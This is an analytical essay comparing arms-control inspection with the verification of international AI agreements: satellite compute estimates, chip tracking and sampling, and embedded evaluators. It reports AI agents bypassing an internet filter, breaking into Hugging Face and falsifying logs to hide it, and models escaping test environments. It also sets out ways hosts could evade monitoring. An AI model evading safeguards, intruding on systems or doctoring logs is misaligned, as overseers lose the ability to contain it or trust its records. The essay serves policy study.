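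Epoch says its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The table applies that range to Colossus 2 and then to a 100-day training run there. The bottom three rows depend on illustrative assumptions about how the owner uses the site.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 676 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Chips | 314,000 | 440,000 | 616,000 |
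| Operations per second at full speed | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²¹ |
| Share of the site on one training run (assumed) | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Utilization (assumed) | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Training compute in 100 days | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁸ |

The high figure is about 20 times the low one. Uncertainty about power accounts for a factor of two, and the assumptions about use account for the remaining factor of ten. Sharper cameras would reduce only the uncertainty about power. Even the low figure is too high if the site is using all its chips to answer customers' requests and none for training.

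An agreement might forbid training runs above a certain number of operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵ operations. At 30 percent utilization, all of Colossus 2 could do that many in a little over four hours. Even if Epoch's estimate is 40 percent too high or too low, the site could clearly break a limit near that level. To tell whether it had, an outside observer would need to know what its chips did over a particular few hours.

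### What the buildings do not reveal

Outside analysts may have to guess even the type of chip a site uses. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a revision for a Huawei site at Wuhu, in eastern China. The estimate of the site's compute fell by 45 percent, from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip) to 53,000, while the estimate of its power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. The analysts had assumed that the site held about 100,000 Huawei chips of a single type, and they now assume a mixture of three types of Huawei chip and one type of Nvidia chip.

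Analysts can often tell whether a building is running. At a site in Inner Mongolia, China, they looked for the colored smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images, water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked in front. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that they judged one building incomplete in March 2026 because there was no vapor above its cooling towers and a crane still stood over it. By May the fans were turning and cars had appeared. These signs don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one for customers.

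Analysts also cannot tell from a building whose model is on the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips at an older Memphis site and Anthropic, a competing AI developer, as their only user. Outsiders know this because Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to take all the site's capacity. Colossus 2 has three users (Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI), and Epoch notes that such arrangements are often secret.

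A model's training data and safeguards exist only as files on the machines, so outside sensors cannot observe them. Remote sensing would almost certainly detect an undisguised 900 MW site but almost certainly miss a forbidden training run inside it, much as satellites in the SALT years could count missile silos but not the warheads on the missiles.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A promise to stop training is a good test of remote monitoring because a company can keep or break it without altering a building. In late September 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing further training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traced the decision to an incident on September 20, when an AI agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access. The Associated Press linked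 it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts and the public date of the pause rely on OpenAI's disclosures.

Outside estimates show OpenAI's facilities growing in the following weeks. On November 1, Epoch raised its estimate of the Abilene site's capacity from 618 to 824 MW and its estimate of the chip count by about 100,000. This is not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because the new chips could have been serving customers or sitting idle, and Epoch's figures measure how much power a site could draw, not how much it does draw.

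A thermal camera might do better. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that a data center's heat changes with its workload and that the company's satellites can detect when a site starts up. SatVu sells these images, so its claim needs independent testing. If it is right, and if 40 percent of Abilene's computing power had been training the paused models, switching those chips off would cut the site's heat output by up to 330 MW, which a satellite might notice. But the heat might hardly change if OpenAI used the chips to serve paying customers instead, so a satellite could miss a real pause. A drop in heat could equally result from maintenance or a week of low demand.

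An observer would also need to know which buildings to watch, since OpenAI rents computing power from other companies. It would be no easier to tell from outside when the pause ended. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Only people inside the company could know when it had reached that point.

### Sales records, spies and employees

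Analysts can also count chips as manufacturers sell them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

A few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain, including TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost all advanced processors. Their sales records could give outsiders a kind of information that American intelligence lacked for the SS-20, which the Soviet Union built for itself. But China also makes its own AI chips, and foreigners are unlikely to see complete records of those sales.

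Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Epoch had located the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips. By November 2026 it estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. The first figure counts chips and the second measures capacity, which is greater for newer chips, but even by the second figure about half the total had not been located. Epoch concentrates on big sites and was not searching for hidden ones, so an intelligence agency with more money and secret sources could probably find more.

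Wasil and colleagues suggest watching customs and bank records for unusual purchases of chips, and measuring the electricity that reaches a suspected site. They also list ways to evade each method. A buyer can use shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips, and a data center inside a power plant would not need a suspicious new power line.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on information from people than on satellite images, which it treats only as a supplement because a determined government could get around them. It describes six "layers" of verification, each of which might eventually be enough to check compliance by itself. Three are technical and involve the chips or devices attached to them, so they need the host's cooperation. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence,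 which includes spies, hacking and intercepted communications.

Human sources may know things that cameras cannot show, such as whether a pause is real. Many people usually work on a leading model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent. A government could make a report less likely by using a small, carefully chosen team. With 30 people and a 0.1 percent chance each, the chance of at least one report would be about 3 percent.

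These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three human methods unclear, and they think AI systems may take over some of the work, leaving fewer people who could talk. Whistleblower programs also work best if the host lets verifiers meet employees regularly, so these programs are only partly remote. National intelligence agencies don't need the host's permission, but they may be unwilling to reveal their evidence, and other governments may not believe them.

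### Small, scattered and disguised clusters

Every data center Epoch has found belongs to someone who was not trying very hard to hide it, so Epoch's record is weak evidence of how well the same methods would work against a government that wanted to conceal one.

Whether satellites can detect an AI facility depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 30 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is five times the 2024 record given by Wasil and colleagues, but less than a fiftieth of the middle estimate for Colossus 2. A hidden cluster of this size could not keep up with the leading companies, but it could exceed a low limit set by an agreement.

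Several small clusters could also share one training run. Baker and colleagues point to the growing success of this approach, called decentralized training. They think it would make it harder to choose which sites to inspect, but that whistleblowers and records of where each chip went could still expose the run.

Larger clusters would have to be disguised. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that satellite images show the transmission lines to large power users, such as aluminum smelters. Since a smelter uses about as much power as a large data center, a government might secretly convert one. The draft suggests sending inspectors to every smelter. Remote sensors could draw attention to a building without establishing its purpose, as happened at the suspected sites in Iraq and North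 Korea. An inspector inside could easily tell racks of servers from a smelter.

A government might put its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would need about 150 MW. It finds that an undersea cable could supply the power and seawater would make cooling easy. Once the cluster was running, satellites would be unlikely to detect its heat except in shallow, calm water, and underwater microphones would be only slightly more effective.

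Repairs are the main obstacle to running a large AI cluster in sealed capsules on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians could not reach the capsules to reseat a cable or clean a connector. A rich government could, however, install many spares and accept long delays.

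Anyone hiding an underwater data center would also have to build it unobserved. The capsules would probably come from one of a few large shipyards, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground site or a disguised factory is a more likely hiding place.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that verifiers could need to search for hidden clusters only once. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onward, they would have to search only for chips sold before it began. But Koopmanschap and Barten also expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail if training a dangerous model comes to require less compute, because smaller clusters fit into more buildings and leave fewer traces. Analysts can look for the power supply that a 150 MW cluster needs, but a single rack of chips could sit in an ordinary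 office.

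## Which benefits of inspection would carry over to AI facilities

No international agreement yet lets one country's inspectors into another country's AI data centers. The value of such visits would depend on conditions that missile bases met but data centers may not. These conditions are different for each benefit of inspection (ground truth, deterrence, predictability and contacts), so some benefits could carry over without the others.

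### Ground truth about chips and software

Missiles change slowly, so an American team that had weighed and measured an SS-20 could rely on the figures for years. The hardware in a data center is almost as stable, since replacing thousands of chips is slow and requires trucks and technicians.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that every advanced AI chip carry a unique identifier. Inspectors could then check the installed chips against a declared inventory, much as START inspectors read the serial numbers of mobile missiles. They could also confirm each chip's type and calculate the site's maximum computing speed. Epoch AI had to guess the mix of chips at Huawei's Wuhu site, but an inspector could have read it off the equipment.

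Inspectors could also study the network. Training a large model requires fast connections between chips, so the wiring helps show whether 10,000 chips can work as one machine or only as many small ones. They could also compare the building with its declared layout, as inspectors do at nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues propose this to make sure no hidden room holds another cluster.

Seals and cameras could keep these findings valid between visits. The IAEA already uses numbered seals that show whether anyone has tampered with a container. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides watch what goes in and out of a data center, as American monitors did at the Votkinsk missile plant. According to the paper, existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could see the pictures, and the arrangement could be ready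 in under two years.

None of this would show what the chips had been doing. Colossus 2 could match the largest training runs of 2024 in a little over four hours, and START gave the host nine hours to bring inspectors to the site they had named. Within nine hours, an operator could finish a forbidden run of this size or stop a longer one, then copy the files elsewhere and start a permitted job, so that inspectors would find the declared chips doing declared work.

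One remedy is to stay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared sites. Another is to make the chips keep a record that inspectors can read later, which Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out in some detail. (Chinchilla is a language model.)

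A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and each chip holds some of them in its memory while it works. In Shavit's scheme, built-in software freezes the chip at random moments, saves a copy of those weights and computes a hash, a short code that in practice only those weights will produce. An inspector later reads the hash and asks the owner for the matching weights, along with a record of the training run that lists the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The two sides then test whether training as recorded would have produced the saved weights. If it would, they can tell from the record whether the run broke the rules.

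Shavit concedes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most such attacks damage the chip, and the damage will still be there when an inspector arrives. The scheme therefore has inspectors check hardware, a task they did well at missile bases, rather than software, which can change in minutes.

Shavit describes the system as a set of open technical problems. One of the harder ones is testing a training record without exposing the owner's secrets. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and he knew of no reliable way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from logging. The draft superintelligence agreement suggests restricting the numerical precision of chips' calculations to help separate AI from other work.

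Ordinary logs, which exist today, are easier to falsify. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs as an obvious way to deceive inspectors, and AI agents, as well as a company's staff, may doctor them. During a safety exercise in July 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters.

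### How many chips to check

A data center's owner could commit itself by declaring all its chips in advance, as the host of a New START inspection did with its warhead counts. Inspectors would then pick serial numbers at random to check.

Shavit proposed this sampling for AI chips. Inspectors would check each sampled chip's serial number, which would also confirm that the owner had not secretly resold the chip. They would then read its log and look for signs of tampering. If a fraction *f* of the chips were altered, inspectors would need ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *f*) checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This is the formula for missiles solved for the number of checks. The table applies it to a site the size of Colossus 2, with 440,000 chips running at 30 percent of full speed.

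| Share of chips altered | Random checks needed | Altered chips | Operations they could perform in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 440 | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 1% | 299 | 4,400 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 5% | 59 | 22,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ |

The 299 checks cover less than a tenth of a percent of the site. Shavit supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so ten inspectors would need about eleven days to do them. But 1 percent of the chips at such a site would be enough for a training run several times larger than the record runs of 2024. Under New START, a cheating scheme too small for inspectors to find easily was also too small to matter much, but the same is true of chips only if the agreement's limit is high.

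Another difference from missiles is that a forbidden training run becomes harder to find as the owner's stock of chips grows, because the run needs a certain number of chips regardless of how many the owner has. Shavit calculates that for a 90 percent chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, inspectors would have to check 771 chips a year if the owner had 100,000 H100s, and about 77,000 if it had 10 million. For a run thirteen times larger, they would have to check only 60 chips a year at the smaller owner and about 6,000 at the larger, because the run would occupy more of the chips.

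Shavit assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that they would require 232,000 checks a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch has since counted about 20 million leading AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed if the chips were as fast as he assumed. Even 460 inspectors would cost very little compared with what companies spend on the chips.

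Shavit's guarantee does not cover training runs just above the limit. If a chip saved a copy of the weights before the run reached the limit, that copy does not prove a violation, because the owner might have stopped training there. His figures therefore guarantee detection only for runs at least twice the limit. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the limit at half the size that worries them.

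The timing of a discovery matters more for AI facilities than it did for missiles. If inspectors had found extra warheads on a Russian missile, Russia could have removed them. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without anyone noticing and run them on ordinary hardware. Catching the training run a month after it ends may allow punishment, but it doesn't undo the violation. Shavit proposes looking for runs at a fraction of the limit and sampling continuously, which takes more checks.

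Deterrence also depends on how much a government could gain by cheating. If the chance of detection is 95 percent, the penalty needs to be only about a nineteenth of that gain to deter cheating. Russia probably had little to gain from a few hundred extra warheads, but a government might believe that a more capable AI system would give it a lasting lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. There may be no credible penalty large enough to outweigh such a gain, so the missile record is a poor guide to how well inspections would deter cheating on AI.

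### Chips that are not on the list

These calculations assume that the forbidden work runs on chips that inspectors can sample. Suppose a country declares 440,000 chips, alters none of them, and trains its forbidden model on 10,000 secret chips in a converted factory. The secret chips make up 2.2 percent of the total, so 135 random checks across all 450,000 would probably find at least one. But the inspectors can sample only the declared chips, so they could check all 440,000 and find nothing.

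The American inspectors who counted 654 SS-20s could not rule out that others were hidden. This problem may be worse for AI, because a computing cluster in a basement doesn't need the crew training and missile tests that a hidden missile force eventually does, which remote intelligence could detect.

Shavit's scheme therefore includes tracking each chip from the factory, which the concentrated supply chain makes easier. Many steps in that chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the nuclear goods under export control has 6 to 59 (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Wasil and colleagues would also send inspectors to chip plants, where the floor area and number of lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, set an upper limit on output. The United States had no such figure for Soviet missile plants in the 1980s.

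Tracking can't account for chips sold before it began. In 2023 Shavit estimated that there were already hundreds of thousands of these. Many lacked the security features his scheme needs, and governments might not be able to find them. He concluded that, because of untracked chips, only training runs above a certain size can be verified. That minimum size has presumably risen, since companies have bought millions of chips since then.

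Finding such chips requires tips and a right to follow them up. Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice challenge inspections, modeled on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Nuclear inspectors gained a similar power after they missed Iraq's undeclared work, and Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened safeguards. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept safeguards that strong at first.

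### Whether declared compute is as informative as declared missiles

American planners learned a good deal about what Russia could do in a war from its warhead declarations, but a rival learns less from a declaration of 440,000 chips. The count does set a ceiling on how much training the owner can do, which is worth knowing. According to Belfield, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as many operations to train as GPT-2. But Shavit points out that researchers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from the number of operations used to train it, and better methods let developers reach the same result with fewer. Two countries with equal numbers of chips could also be in very different positions if one used them for training and the other used them to serve customers.

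Compute also changes faster than missile forces do. Russia's declared warheads rose by 6 percent in the year to September 2022, while Epoch raised its estimate for OpenAI's Abilene site by a third in one update. If governments exchanged figures every six months, as they did under New START, they would often plan with old numbers.

A rival might therefore learn more from notifications than from a count of chips. Belfield expects governments to require companies to report large training runs before they start, and two governments could pass these reports on to each other, much as the United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches. A rival would learn something about intentions from a notice that a run ten times larger than any before will begin in March. Companies would resist, because they guard this information closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*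 (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish.

Even accurate figures on compute might not reassure rival governments. Russian and American declarations were reassuring partly because each country expected the other to stay within an agreed limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. No such limit exists for compute, so a government that learns its rival has twice as many chips as it thought may order more. Donald Trump rejected international limits on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, saying the United States opposed anything that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

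Of the four benefits, predictability depends least on inspectors. They made declared missile numbers believable but supplied few of them. Inspectors could also make declared compute figures believable, but those figures would be less useful than the missile numbers were.

### Who would meet whom

START's inspectors and escorts did the same job for their two governments, so each side knew what the other was putting up with.

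An AI inspection would rarely be so symmetrical. Most American data centers belong to companies, and a Chinese inspector in Texas would meet a site manager, some technicians, a company lawyer and probably a government escort. The manager would have no counterpart visiting China. The researchers who train the models would have the most to learn from each other, but they might not be in the building, since they use the chips remotely.

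Privately owned facilities can be inspected. Chemical weapons inspectors visit plants that make toxic chemicals, and the draft superintelligence agreement cites the American rule that meat producers cannot slaughter animals without a government inspector on site. But meat inspectors work for the producer's own government, whereas AI companies would need to admit inspectors from a foreign rival. The US government would need the power under American law to require this.

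Visits to developers' offices would give inspectors better contacts. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors review code, check that safeguards are in place and interview staff about security concerns. Missile inspectors had no equivalent of those interviews. Staff would have to feel safe talking, and there is already reason to worry that they would not. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

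### The access that outsiders have had

Some outsiders have been inside AI companies, and their experience is the nearest thing to evidence on what AI inspections might find.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. Hugging Face could see from its own systems that intruders had broken in, but reviewers needed records from inside OpenAI to explain how the agents had worked together and what they seemed to be after. This supports the case for ground truth, since no satellite or sales record could have explained this. But METR did its review after the event and with OpenAI's consent, much as the three congressmen visited the Krasnoyarsk radar. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR was also investigating cases in which Anthropic's models had got out of test environments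 and into other organizations' systems.

In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outside testers usually saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support it. A day later, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, much as inspectors did with declarations under New START.

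Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, including METR and Apollo, on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the access Altman had promised.

Anthropic and OpenAI still control much of how they are evaluated. As late as October 5, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it would remove only confidential information, and that evaluators could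 disclose whether it had made major cuts. Another difficulty is that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and runs a joint business group with it. A START inspector reported to a government that the host did not pay and could not dismiss.

Unlike evaluators, who rely on promises, the European Union has legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, demand access to them, including their source code, and fine companies that refuse. The Commission can do much of this without visiting a data center. It has had these powers for less than four months, so there is little evidence yet of what such evaluations will find.

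The United States and China have agreed only to talk. In September they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The sentences announcing these plans do not mention visits. Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterward he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Inspectors would have great trouble checking that promise, because it concerns how officers use software in a crisis.

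| Access | Who examines whom | Who sets the terms | One state inspecting another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the Hugging Face incident | METR examined OpenAI's agents | The company | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Private groups examine Anthropic and OpenAI | Mostly the companies | No |
| EU evaluations | The European Commission examines companies' models | EU law | No, though many of the companies are foreign |
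| US–China dialogue | Officials exchange views and warnings | The two governments | No |

The EU's power comes closest, because a public authority can use it on an unwilling American or Chinese company. But the power applies as a condition of doing business in Europe, and it gives neither the US nor China a right to inspect European facilities in return.

The incident channel could still lead to stronger verification. In Baker's history, all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need technical staff. Those staff would be the first people on both sides with a shared job in AI safety.

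### Theft of secrets

Companies and governments reasonably fear that inspectors would steal trade secrets or the models themselves. An inspector who saw a warhead could not take it home, but one who copied a model's weights would have the whole product. The political climate for inspections is also poor. The Shenzhen summit took place amid disputes over chip exports and a scandal at Nvidia involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

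Inspectors can do some of their work without going near the secrets. Shavit suggests removing the storage drives and taking the chosen chips to a neutral site, so that no foreigner enters the data center. Inspectors can compare the hashes without seeing the weights, so the hashes serve the same purpose as the covers on reentry vehicles. Baker argues that with secure methods like these, the remaining worry would be inspectors' closeness to sensitive equipment, which states accepted in the nuclear case.

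START's covers hid only what inspectors did not need to see, but an evaluator judging whether a model is dangerous may need to see exactly what the company wants to hide. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap had already led to arguments and cuts in reports. The companies have discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The reply to the theft objection is therefore strong for counting chips, plausible but unproven for checking the size of a training run, and weak for judging what a model can do.

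Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the RAND Corporation's five security levels, the level meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. If that is still true, a government that wants a company's model weights may have easier ways to get them than sending an inspector under escort.

### Monitoring built into chips

Inspectors might seem unnecessary if chips could report their own use. Nvidia has already sold graphics chips that detected whether their owners were mining a cryptocurrency. Belfield describes another proposal, in which an auditor would send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about its work.

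Such monitoring would be continuous, unlike inspection visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as possible today but labor-intensive. According to work it cites, the most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. Such an audit combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

Chip monitoring would run on equipment in the host's possession. Wasil and colleagues list ways to defeat it, such as modifying the chip's built-in software or faking its location. Shavit thinks remote reports might deter most owners but not a government with skilled hackers, so he adds inspections. Chip monitoring could greatly reduce the number of visits, but inspectors would still have to open a sample of machines to confirm that the monitors were genuine.

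### Whether satellites and sales records are enough

Satellites are nearly enough to verify some rules. If an agreement only limited the size of data centers, satellites could check most of it, as they counted missile silos under SALT, and inspectors would add little. Governments that distrust inspectors might choose such a rule for that reason, just as Senator Bond preferred limits the United States could verify by itself.

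Satellite images and sales records cannot show whether a facility is following a rule about training. Sales records also go out of date when a buyer resells a chip or moves it to an unmonitored building. Having an inspector read the chip's serial number in the rack is the surest way to confirm that it is still where its owner says it is.
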